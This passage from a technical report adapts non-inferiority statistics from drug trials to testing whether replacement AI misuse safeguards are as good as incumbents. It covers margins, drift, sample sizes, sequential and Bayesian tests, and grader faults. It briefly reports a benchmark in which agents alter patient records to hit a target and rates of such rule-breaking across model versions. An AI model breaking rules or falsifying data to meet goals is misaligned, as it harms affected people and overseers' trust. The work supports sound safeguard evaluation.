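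The FDA also quotes a 1995 policy statement in which President Clinton and Vice President Gore called for new treatments to be as effective as approved ones when a disease is life-threatening, or when it is contagious and seriously endangers other people. The concern about contagion applies directly to safeguards, because they also protect third parties. In practice, however, the FDA allows some loss of effectiveness even for life-threatening conditions, as the reteplase example shows.

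A developer should treat the *M*₂ of 2 points as a firm limit. The FDA is more flexible with drugs and may still accept a result whose interval extends slightly past *M*₂ but stays well below *M*₁. When *M*₁ is 76 points, however, a loss of 10 or even 20 points is also well below it, so staying under *M*₁ is little reassurance.

### When the incumbent does better or worse than expected

If the incumbent lets through 4%, a margin of 2 percentage points allows 50% more successful attacks. If the incumbent lets through only 0.5% of the new test prompts, the same margin allows five times as many successful attacks as the incumbent does.

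Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*, dealt with this problem in D3, a trial of whether two drugs can control HIV in children as well as three. They had expected the virus to rebound in 12% of the control group and had set a margin of 10 percentage points. If only 1% of that group had a rebound, the same margin would allow a rate of 11% on two drugs, eleven times as high. They therefore drew up a curve that sets the margin according to the control group's rate: 10 points if the rate is 9% or more, 8 points at 5%, and 5 points at 1%. They also cite FDA advice to use a 4-point margin in similar trials when the expected rate is below 2%.

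If researchers read the margin off the curve after the trial, they use the same data to choose the margin and to test against it, which raises the chance of approving an inferior treatment. Quartagno and colleagues compensate by using a stricter significance level whenever the margin changes, which keeps the chance of this error below 3%, close to the intended 2.5%.

An AI developer could set a similar rule, such as a margin of half the incumbent's measured failure rate, capped at 2 percentage points. The rule would need the same kind of statistical correction. The D3 margins would be far too generous for many safeguards. At a control rate of 4%, the D3 curve gives a margin of 7.25 points, which would allow the failure rate to nearly triple.

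Other medical margins are also wide when expressed in points. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 trials. Among the 112 with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was 10 points, but the failure rate in their control groups averaged 18%, compared with 4% in the running example. Expressed as an odds ratio, the median margin would let the running example's failure rate rise from 4% to about 6.8%. On that scale, the 2-point margin is somewhat stricter than usual medical practice.

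### Highly effective HIV prevention

HIV prevention researchers have also found that preserving half the effect gives a strange result when the existing treatment works very well. In *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025) plan a trial among women in sub-Saharan Africa with long-acting cabotegravir, an injection that prevents infection, as the control. It lowers the rate of new infections by an estimated 92.8% (95% confidence interval 76.1% to 97.8%).

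To preserve half of cabotegravir's effect on the logarithmic scale, a new drug would have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues worry that this requirement could rule out useful drugs that are cheaper, easier to deliver or easier to keep taking. They propose the *inferred efficacy* criterion, which instead uses the standard that a placebo trial would have had to meet. Earlier HIV prevention trials had to show that a drug prevented at least 30% of infections, which is equivalent to preserving only 13.6% of cabotegravir's effect.

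If 3% of women would become infected with HIV each year without any drug, about 300 of every 10,000 women would be infected in a year. That number would be about 22 with cabotegravir, 80 with a drug that just met the half-effect standard, and 210 with one that just met the 30% standard.

How lenient the 30% standard is depends heavily on the method of analysis. If cabotegravir leaves 7.2% of infections and the new drug is allowed to leave 70%, the new drug could have up to 9.7 times as many infections as cabotegravir and still pass. But the fixed-margin method uses the cautious end of the interval, at which cabotegravir leaves 23.9% of infections. That lowers the permitted ratio to 2.9. For the half-effect standard, the same method permits a ratio of 2.05.

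Making the new trial larger can't remove uncertainty about the old drug. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues calculate that with most methods, no trial would be large enough to give a new drug that prevented 90% of infections a 90% chance of passing. But an AI developer can reduce its uncertainty about the existing safeguard by running more stored prompts offline with that safeguard switched off.

The concern with HIV drugs is that preserving half is too demanding, but that criterion is far too lenient for the safeguard in the running example. The main reason for the difference is that a new HIV drug gives women another choice, and those who do well on cabotegravir can stay on it, whereas everyone loses the old classifier when a developer replaces it. The HIV criterion would let the replacement fail 56% of the time. That might be acceptable for a cheap filter on traffic that now has no protection,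 but not for the replacement of a classifier that fails 4% of the time.

### Relative and absolute standards

A margin measured from the existing safeguard is a relative standard. Railway engineers have a version called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Global Railway Review describes it as comparing a new system with an equivalent reference system. When engineers can't use such a comparison or the other standard method, they estimate the risk explicitly and may then apply absolute limits, such as a maximum rate for technical failures that could be catastrophic.

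France has written a similar principle into law under the name GAME, "overall at least equivalent". A 2003 decree set the requirement for new urban systems, according to an early guide from STRMTG, the government's technical service for guided transport. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) covers public guided transport under the current rules, and its *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the principle to automated road transport.

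Taken literally, "at least as good" means a margin of zero. A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is a superiority test, and a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass it only about 2.5% of the time. A developer who wants to adopt cheaper, equally good safeguards therefore has to allow some margin, however small.

An absolute standard sets a limit on risk that doesn't depend on the safeguard already in use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that the assistant increases expected large-scale harm by no more than a threshold, *T*, which could be measured in deaths per year or in financial damage.

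The developer first has a red team try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. It then estimates three levels of harm: without the assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the safeguards in place. The estimate with safeguards depends on how many would-be attackers the extra time and effort would deter. Subtracting the estimated harm without the assistant from this figure gives the increase in risk. If the increase is above *T*, the developer doesn't release the assistant. After release, the developer keeps testing and has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes *T*.

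To compare the two standards in the running example, suppose one successful attempt in 10,000 leads to a large-scale harm and the developer sets *T* at 0.025 such harms a year, or one every 40 years.

| Harmful attempts per year | Expected large-scale harms per year at a 4% failure rate | At 6% | Highest failure rate that keeps risk within *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 12.5% |
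| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 2.5% |

With 10,000 attempts a year, even the incumbent is over the limit, but a relative test would still approve an equally inadequate candidate. It also would not account for the greater harm done at the same failure rate if a more capable model gives attackers more dangerous answers. An absolute standard can account for both the number of attempts and the harm from each failure. It also holds all developers to the same limit, whereas under a relative standard, a developer whose current safeguard fails 30% of the time could replace it with one that fails 31% of the time.

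The relative standard has the advantage of needing much less information. The developer compares two failure rates on the same attacks and doesn't need to know how many people attempt misuse or how often a successful attempt leads to disaster. Estimates of how often success leads to disaster, in particular, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the highest acceptable failure rate in the middle row would be 0.5% instead of 5%.

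A relative standard also stops a developer from giving up protection it already has. With 2,000 attempts a year, the absolute standard would allow the failure rate to triple. That might be within the agreed limit, but it would make people less safe merely because the limit left room for it.

A developer can use whichever of the two standards is stricter. In the table, the ceiling would then be 6% with 2,000 attempts, 5% with 5,000, and 2.5% with 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, the developer needs a better safeguard than the incumbent, so showing non-inferiority isn't enough.

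### Drift from repeated replacement

A small loss may be acceptable once, but developers replace their safeguards repeatedly, so the losses can add up. Suppose the incumbent fails to stop 4% of harmful attempts, and each of five successors has a failure rate 1 percentage point higher than the one before. Each successor can pass a large enough test with a 2-point margin, because the developer compares it only with its predecessor. After the fifth replacement, 9% of harmful attempts succeed.

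A slightly inferior treatment becomes the control in the next trial, where a treatment that is slightly worse again can pass. Medical researchers call this *biocreep*. Requiring each new safeguard to preserve only a fraction of its predecessor's effect would make the problem much worse. If the first successor preserved half of the original 76-point effect and the second preserved half of what remained, the failure rate would reach 61% after two replacements.

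The remedy is to compare every candidate with the original incumbent. With a margin of 2 points, the ceiling stays at 6%. The first successor, at 5%, can still pass. The second, at 6%, is worse than the original by the full margin, so it has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. Later successors have a smaller chance.

Comparing new safeguards with the original one is easier for software than for drugs. A developer can store the original classifier and run it on today's prompts without exposing anyone to an outdated safeguard. Anthropic's older pair of classifiers served as a fixed reference of this kind in 2026.

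The original classifier shouldn't be the only reference, however, because attackers may have learned how to get past it. If it now lets through 12% of attacks and the current safeguard lets through 5%, a candidate that lets through 13% is within 2 points of the original but far worse than what is in use. The candidate should therefore have to pass against both the original and the current safeguard. If a successor is clearly better than the original, the developer should make it the new long-term reference. Otherwise, later replacements could gradually lose the improvement.

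### Evidence of drift

Gladstone and Vach examined whether the margins in medical trials are strict enough to prevent a gradual decline. For each of their 174 trials, they simulated 10,000 trials of the same size with the same margin, drawing the new treatment's true effect at random. They counted how often a treatment that passed was actually worse than the control.

How much loss of protection to allow depends on how many of the treatments entering trials are worse. Gladstone and Vach focus on a scenario in which 69% are. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. On average across the trials, testing reduced the share of worse treatments from 69% to 52%. Testing reduced the share to 36% if half were worse at the start, and to 68% if 84% were.

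These figures come from a model, and the 69% is an assumption. They count a treatment as worse however small the difference, so they don't measure how much patients lose. But they suggest that ordinary margins offer limited protection if most new treatments are slightly worse. Most new safeguards designed mainly to save money could well be slightly worse too, since engineers have less reason to expect them to be better than the one already in use.

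For AI models, there is some direct evidence about changes from one version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a performance target. In one scenario, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and the agent can alter the patients' records. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each with two variants, and a panel of four AI models judges whether the agent deliberately broke the rules.

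The current results compare newer models from nine product families with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance could explain, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Across all nine families, the average change was an increase of 1.3 points, but the median was a decrease of 1.3 points, so there was no consistent direction.

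Li and colleagues conclude that a newer model isn't necessarily safer, and the two large increases support that. But these were sudden changes in the models' own behaviour, so they are weak evidence about gradual drift in safeguards. Each comparison also covers a single step between two versions, whereas drift builds up over several. The benchmark is too small to detect the drift in the running example, a loss of 1 point per generation, because with about 80 runs per model, a single run changes the violation rate by 1.25 points.

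## How many tests are needed

In the running example, the existing safeguard lets through 4% of harmful attempts, and the developer will accept a new one that lets through up to 2 percentage points more. The number of test prompts needed depends on that margin and on how often the two safeguards give different results.

### Running both safeguards on the same prompts

When every prompt goes through both safeguards, only prompts that get past exactly one of them affect the difference between the failure rates. Let *b* be the share of prompts that get past only the candidate, and *c* the share that get past only the incumbent. The difference in failure rates is *d* = *b* − *c*. The *discordance*, the share of prompts that get past exactly one safeguard, is *D* = *b* + *c*.

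Each prompt scores +1 if it gets past only the candidate, −1 if it gets past only the incumbent, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the measured difference. The variance of a single score is *D* − *d*², where *D* is the probability that a prompt gets past exactly one of the two safeguards and *d* is the true difference. When *d* is small, the variance is almost exactly *D*, so the standard error with *n* prompts is about √(*D*/*n*).

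The candidate passes if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin, *M*. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is worse by the full margin, the upper end lies 1.645 standard errors above the measured difference. The developer also wants an equally good candidate to pass 80% of the time. By chance, such a candidate's measured difference will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero in 80% of tests. The margin therefore has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors wide, which gives

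*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *D* / *M*²

Suppose that 2% of prompts get past only the candidate, 2% past only the incumbent and 2% past both. Each safeguard then fails on 4% of prompts, and the discordance, the share of prompts that get past exactly one of them, is also 4%. With a 2-point margin, the developer needs 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or 619 prompts.

If each safeguard is tested on separate prompts, 2*p*(1 − *p*) replaces *D* in the formula, where *p* is the failure rate. The developer would then need 1,188 prompts per safeguard, or 2,376 in all. Sharing prompts reduces the total most when the safeguards fail on the same ones. If their failures were independent, the discordance would be 7.7% and the developer would need 1,188 shared prompts, still half as many as with separate prompts.

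| Discordance | Prompts for a 2-point margin | For a 1-point margin | For a half-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,237 | 4,947 |
| 4% | 619 | 2,474 | 9,893 |
| 8% | 1,237 | 4,947 | 19,785 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Stricter error limits increase it less. Lowering the 5% limit to 2.5% raises the number from 619 to 785 prompts, and keeping the 5% limit but raising the power from 80% to 90% raises it to 857.

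### What passes

The next table shows how often candidates of different quality would pass, with the discordance held at 4%.

| True failure rate compared with the incumbent | Chance of passing with 619 prompts | With 2,474 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Equal | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 point higher | 34% | 80% |
| 1.5 points higher | 15% | 34% |
| 2 points higher (at the margin) | 5% | 5% |
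| 3 points higher | 0.2% | Nearly 0% |

A candidate that is 1 point worse is within the agreed margin, but it would fail the smaller test about two times in three. If engineers expect their cheaper classifier to be slightly worse, they should subtract the expected loss from *M* in the formula. An expected loss of 1 point roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

With 619 prompts, the result depends on about 25 discordant ones, meaning those that get past only one of the two safeguards. The candidate passes if 14 get past only the candidate and 11 past only the incumbent, but fails if the split is 15 to 10. The formula is only approximate with so few discordant prompts, and a candidate exactly at the margin would actually pass about 6% of the time.

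A test large enough to detect a big improvement may be far too small to rule out a modest loss. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a study of whether a safety layer helps language models respond properly to conversations that involve risk. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 197 such conversations per model to detect a difference that amounts to about 10 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. But 197 conversations could rule out a 2-point loss only if the responses with and without the layer differed in quality in no more than about 1.3% of them.

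### Discordance in compressed models

The developer needs to estimate the discordance before choosing the size of the test. A pilot with a few hundred prompts can give a rough estimate. The best public evidence on discordance comes from compressed language models, which use less memory because they store numbers less precisely. Developers often claim that a compressed model is as good as the original, much as they might claim that a cheaper safeguard is as good as the current one.

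Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 model comparisons from public question-by-question results. The median discordance was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy (2.2 points). Singh used the formula above to calculate how many questions each benchmark would need.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Questions for a 2-point margin | For a 1-point margin | Per model for a 2-point margin, if unpaired |
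|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 2,076 | 7,617 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 2,993 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 4,735 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 8,656 | 7,727 |
| All benchmarks | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,420 | 7,722 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because compression changes fewer of its results. A developer therefore can't judge how many prompts a test needs from how difficult they are.

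Equal scores can also hide large changes. In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, 34 of the original's correct answers became wrong after compression and 34 wrong ones became correct. A new safeguard with the same failure rate as the current one could likewise let through many attacks that the current one stops.

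Singh presents these numbers as the requirement for equivalence tests, which check for differences in both directions, but the formula fits a one-sided test, such as a non-inferiority test. Singh's appendix explains why each of the two one-sided tests uses the value 1.645, but this addresses only the error rate. An equivalence test can fail in either direction, which also lowers its power. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the usual formula for two models that are truly equal. It splits the 20% chance of failure between the two sides, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and requires about 39% more questions. For MMLU at a 2-point margin, the number rises from 2,164 to about 3,000. With 2,164, the power would be about 60% instead of 80%. A developer planning a non-inferiority test can use Singh's numbers unchanged if the discordance is similar.

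Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and excluded one that didn't meet the audit's rules. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks it covered, so outsiders couldn't run the paired test. Five gave too little information, or the wrong kind, for Singh to assess the size of the test.

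Ten of the other 11 had enough questions for a 2-point margin across the range of discordance Singh considered plausible. The eleventh, the paper on a compression method called GPTQ, had 1,838 questions and needed between 1,364 and 4,328. The 39% correction shouldn't change the result for the ten, because Singh calculates that each could detect a difference of half the margin or less. Singh therefore found more fault with the reporting than with the size of the tests, and doesn't call any of the claims false. But none of the papers reported the discordance, so Singh had to estimate it from other models.

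*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) states a margin of 3 points on 542 programming tasks for its compressed models, and discloses that the margin was chosen after seeing the data. In a paired non-inferiority test, the corrected *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss equalled the margin) was below 0.001 for one model size and 0.051 for two others. Those two narrowly missed the usual 0.05 limit and would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

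Singh compared GPTQ with a rival method, AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods need a sample of text, and Singh repeated the comparison with five random samples. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. Training a safeguard classifier also involves chance, so a developer should test the exact version it plans to deploy, and test again after retraining.

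### Small public test sets

Many public safety tests are too small for a 2-point margin. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only part of a set. A 2-point margin is feasible with 500 prompts only if the discordance is about 3% or less, and with 100 prompts only if it is below 0.7%.

Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reported that OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. Beyer's team compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public test sets, estimating the scores by counting pixels in a chart.

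| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts handled correctly, automated grading | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| The same prompts, human grading | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The *p*-value here is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. The public data support only half of the claim, and even that half depends on the automated grader. Beyer and colleagues say the original finding is still well supported, because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal sets.

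A weakness of the reanalysis is that it treats the two models' results as separate samples, although both models received the same prompts. o1 wrongly refused 18 of the harmless prompts and Claude refused 28. If Claude refused all 18 of the prompts that o1 refused, plus 10 more, a paired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.002. If the two models refused entirely different prompts, the *p*-value would be about 0.18. Nobody can tell which value is closer to the correct one without the results for each prompt.

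More prompts would reduce random error but not the error from a biased grader. The gap between the models on harmful prompts was almost 9 points with one grader and 2 with another, so the developer should have people check a sample of the grades before paying for a larger test.

### Rare failures

If a safety measure stops all *n* attempts to get past it, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* holds because a measure with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of stopping every attempt. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. A test with no failures in 300 attempts therefore rules out rates above about 1% with about 95% confidence.

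To rule out a failure rate above 5 in 10,000 this way, the developer would need 6,000 attempts without a failure. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 4 in 10,000 would pass this test only about 9% of the time.

If the incumbent fails in only 5 of every 10,000 conversations, a 2-point margin is far too wide. The developer could instead set the margin as a ratio, *R*, and try to show, for example, that the candidate doesn't double the rate. When failures are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of failures. If the candidate is equally good and both safeguards handle the same amount of traffic, the total number of failures needed is

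4 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln *R*)²

| Increase to rule out | Failures needed, both safeguards together | Conversations at 5 failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 21 | 42,000 |
| Twofold | 52 | 104,000 |
| One and a half times | 151 | 302,000 |

Most of those conversations add almost nothing to the comparison. With harmful prompts that succeed 4% of the time, the developer could collect 52 failures from 1,300 attempts. But the result would apply to those prompts, and the ratio might differ in ordinary conversations.

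An *exact test* calculates probabilities from the counts themselves rather than from an approximation. If the two safeguards are equally good, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. If the candidate fails at double the rate, two thirds of the failures will come from it on average. With 52 failures in total, the candidate passes the exact test if 28 or fewer are its own. A candidate with double the failure rate would pass about 4% of the time, and an equally good one would pass about 76% of the time, slightly less than the 80% given by the formula.

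Approximate methods can mislead when there are few discordant results. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which a bootstrap interval excluded zero, which suggested a real difference. A bootstrap interval estimates chance error by resampling the data thousands of times. But the exact version of McNemar's test, which checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split among discordant results, gave a *p*-value of 0.0625. Five discordant questions that all favour the same side would give this value, because a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row once in 16 tries. The evidence was therefore weaker than the interval suggested.

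### Attempts that resemble each other

All these formulas treat each attempt as separate evidence, but 20 attempts by one attacker are likely to share the same tricks. If each attacker makes *k* attempts and the correlation between results for the same attacker is *ρ*, the developer has to multiply the number of attempts by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*

With 20 attempts per attacker and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8. The running example then needs about 2,970 attempts from 149 attackers, up from 619 attempts.

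Recruiting more attackers is more efficient than asking each one for more attempts. With 5 attempts each, the multiplier falls to 1.8, and about 1,115 attempts from 223 attackers would be enough. With fewer than about 124 attackers, no number of attempts would be enough, because at this correlation even unlimited attempts by one person give no more information than five independent attempts.

The number of paired tests needed depends on the correlation between the differences in results, not between the results themselves. A skilled attacker may beat both safeguards more often than others, but that skill largely cancels out when the two results are compared. A trick that works only against the candidate still affects the differences. The developer should therefore estimate this correlation from paired pilot data.

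The same problem arises when testers write several versions of one prompt, or run a prompt repeatedly because the model's answers vary. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical safety, has 24 scenarios with the same number of prompts in each. To compare two systems, it calculates the difference between them in each scenario and runs the statistical test on those 24 differences, however many prompts there are. Another common remedy is to resample whole groups of prompts instead of single prompts, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that this doesn't work with very few groups.

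### Looking at the results early

If a developer checks the results every week and stops as soon as the candidate passes, the candidate gets several chances to pass by luck. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that if researchers compare two equally good treatments and test at the 5% level each time they look, they will find a false difference in 14% of trials with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Repeated looks also make false passes more likely in non-inferiority tests.

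*Group-sequential* methods correct for a planned number of looks at the data. Pocock's version uses the same stricter significance level at each look, which is 1.58% for five looks. He applies it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if the researchers had planned five looks. The final difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it was not significant at 1.58%, so he calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

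The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very strict significance threshold at the first analysis and one close to the usual 5% at the last. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial in intensive care, sets thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three analyses, which raised the planned number of patients only from 546 to 560. A similar increase would raise the 619 prompts in the running example to about 635. Newer *alpha-spending* methods distribute the permitted false-positive risk over the course of the test, so the analyses don't have to be evenly spaced.

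Stopping a test early because the candidate is doing badly doesn't need this correction, because it can't increase the chance of approving a bad safeguard. However, it will sometimes end the test of a good one. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that uncorrected stopping of this kind kept the error rate below 5% but lowered power well below the planned 80%.

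### Tests that allow a look at any time

Red-teamers often can't say in advance when they will look at the results or how many attempts they will make. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary *p*-value after each new result is certain to find a false difference eventually. They instead use a test that works like a series of bets.

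To apply the method to the rare failures above, a developer who wants to rule out a doubling of the failure rate starts with a stake of 1. The developer multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time the incumbent fails and by 0.75 each time the candidate fails. If the candidate's failure rate is double, two thirds of the failures are the candidate's and the average multiplier is 1, so the developer can't expect the stake to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every failure and approve the candidate as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of approving a candidate that doubles the failure rate.

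In the best case, this test could end after eight failures, if all of them were the incumbent's. If it lasts for 52 failures, the candidate can account for at most 26 of them and still pass, compared with 28 in the exact test, where the developer checks the results only once. The limit is lower because this test lets the developer check at any time. The developer can also continue past 52 failures if the result is still unclear.

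The same idea can produce a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the tester fixed the number of tests in advance.

These methods allow flexible stopping, but they don't correct for a biased choice of prompts. Zhou and colleagues study audits in which testers use earlier results to decide what to try next. Such an audit can show that a system has a weak spot, sometimes after only 20 observations, but it can't estimate the average failure rate because the testers deliberately look for difficult cases. Passing the audit is evidence of general robustness only if the testers' strategy would have found a weak spot that existed.

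Testers can also stop when their estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is favourable. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI software that does this. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. The scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. This was acceptable because Pilditch aimed to estimate scores to within 2.5 points. A 2.2-point difference would be too large for a developer with a 2-point margin, who would have to set a stricter precision target and save fewer trials.

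When the measured success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping. It does this because a model that succeeds only occasionally is very different from one that never does. The nine tests didn't use this feature, since their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. Rates below 1% may be normal in tests of safeguards.

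### Bayesian analysis

Pilditch's software uses *Bayesian* statistics. It combines the test data with a *prior*, which is how plausible each failure rate was considered before the test, to calculate a probability for each possible failure rate. A developer can then find how likely it is that the candidate's failure rate is below the 6% ceiling (the incumbent's 4% plus the 2-point margin).

With little data, the answer depends heavily on the prior. The table treats the incumbent's 4% as known and shows the probability that the candidate is below the ceiling.

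| Prior belief about the candidate | After 2 failures in 60 attempts | After 20 failures in 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (expects 2%, with the weight of 200 attempts) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Neutral (every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely) | 72% | Over 99% |
| Sceptical (expects 10%, with the weight of 100 attempts) | 25% | 98% |

After 60 attempts, someone with an optimistic prior would approve the candidate, while someone with a sceptical prior would reject it on the same data. After 600 attempts, they would nearly agree. Engineers who built the candidate are likely to be optimistic about it, so the developer should choose the prior before the test and also report the results under a sceptical prior. A prior based on earlier tests of the same classifier can legitimately reduce the number of prompts needed if those tests used similar attacks.

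Default priors also need checking. For yes-or-no results, the default in Pilditch's software gives a 95% probability that the average success rate is between about 5% and 95%. That is reasonable for an exam, but a failure rate of 5 in 10,000 is about five standard deviations from the centre of this prior. With little data, the prior would pull the estimated failure rate upward, possibly for both safeguards, which could hide a difference between them. Users can change the default.

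Bayesian models can also handle related attempts by estimating how much results vary between prompts and between groups of prompts. They make estimates for small groups more stable by pulling them towards the overall average. This can be dangerous when testing a safeguard, because if the candidate is much worse on chemical weapons and there are only 30 such prompts, the model may pull that result towards the better average and understate the loss.

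Bayesian probabilities don't depend on when the developer stops testing, so some researchers regard corrections for checking results early as unnecessary. If the prior is realistic, a candidate that reaches a 95% probability of being acceptable will be acceptable about 95% of the time, even if the developer checked often. But each extra check gives an unacceptable candidate another chance to reach 95%. A developer who has promised to pass no more than 5% of unacceptable candidates has to simulate the stopping rule to confirm that it meets that limit.

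## Whether the test could have detected a worse safeguard

The sample sizes in the previous section are based on the assumption that a worse safeguard produces more recorded failures. It may not if the attacks are too weak to get past either safeguard, or if the grader (the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful) misses the failures. Adding prompts doesn't solve either problem, because it makes the estimate more precise but the measured difference between the safeguards is still too small.

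### Assay sensitivity and constancy

*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the FDA's edition of the ICH guideline on control groups, describes which results are evidence of *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to distinguish effective treatments from less effective ones. If a test finds one safeguard clearly worse than another, that result shows the test can detect a difference. If it finds them about equal, the result isn't evidence that the test can detect a difference, because a test that can't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones would also find them about equal.

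*Constancy* is the assumption that the incumbent protects as well in the new test as it did in the earlier test that showed it was effective. A developer relies on this assumption to estimate how much better the candidate is than no safeguard when the new test has no unprotected arm.

Assay sensitivity is a property of the new test, while constancy is about how that test relates to an old one, and either can fail without the other. If attackers have learned to beat the incumbent, constancy fails, but a test that uses their methods may still separate good safeguards from bad ones very well. If the incumbent works as well as ever but the grader misses most harmful answers, constancy holds but assay sensitivity is poor. In *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, Julious (2011) uses "ABC" to stand for assay sensitivity, bias and constancy. He advises keeping the patients and the main outcome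 essentially the same in the old and new trials. For safeguards, that means using similar attacks and the same definition of a failure.

### Why careless tests tend to pass

Many mistakes in a trial make two treatments look more alike than they are. This hurts a company running a superiority trial, which needs to show a difference, but helps one running a non-inferiority trial, which needs to show that there is no large difference. The FDA text therefore warns that researchers may have much less incentive to prevent such mistakes in non-inferiority trials. Most of the mistakes it lists have a counterpart in tests of safeguards.

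| Problem in a drug trial | Counterpart in a safeguard test |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | A software fault leaves the safeguard switched off in both arms |
| Patients would have recovered anyway | The model refuses the prompts without any help |
| Patients also take another medicine that works | Another layer blocks the attacks in both arms |
| Patients don't have the disease | The prompts aren't really harmful |
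| Doctors expect everyone to improve, and record it | The grader marks nearly every answer as safe |

A developer has good reason to remove mistakes that only add random noise, because they widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show. The mistakes in the table are more dangerous because they can let a safeguard pass when it should fail.

Hiding which safeguard produced each answer doesn't stop an assessor from favoring the new one. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* points out that an assessor who prefers the new treatment can help it without knowing who received it, by recording similar outcomes for everyone.

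*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on attacks that disguise a request in code, lists faults that the team found in its own software. The grader counted an answer as a refusal if the model merely repeated the coded text. The team had also adopted, tested and documented a screening step without connecting it to the program that produced the runs. The paper notes that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default", and that such a result gives nobody a reason to look for the fault.

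### A fivefold difference that passes

Suppose 5% of the prompts in a test are hard to block. The existing safeguard misses 10% of them and the new one misses 50%. Both block all the other prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Past the incumbent | Past the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| All | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 50 (2.5%) |

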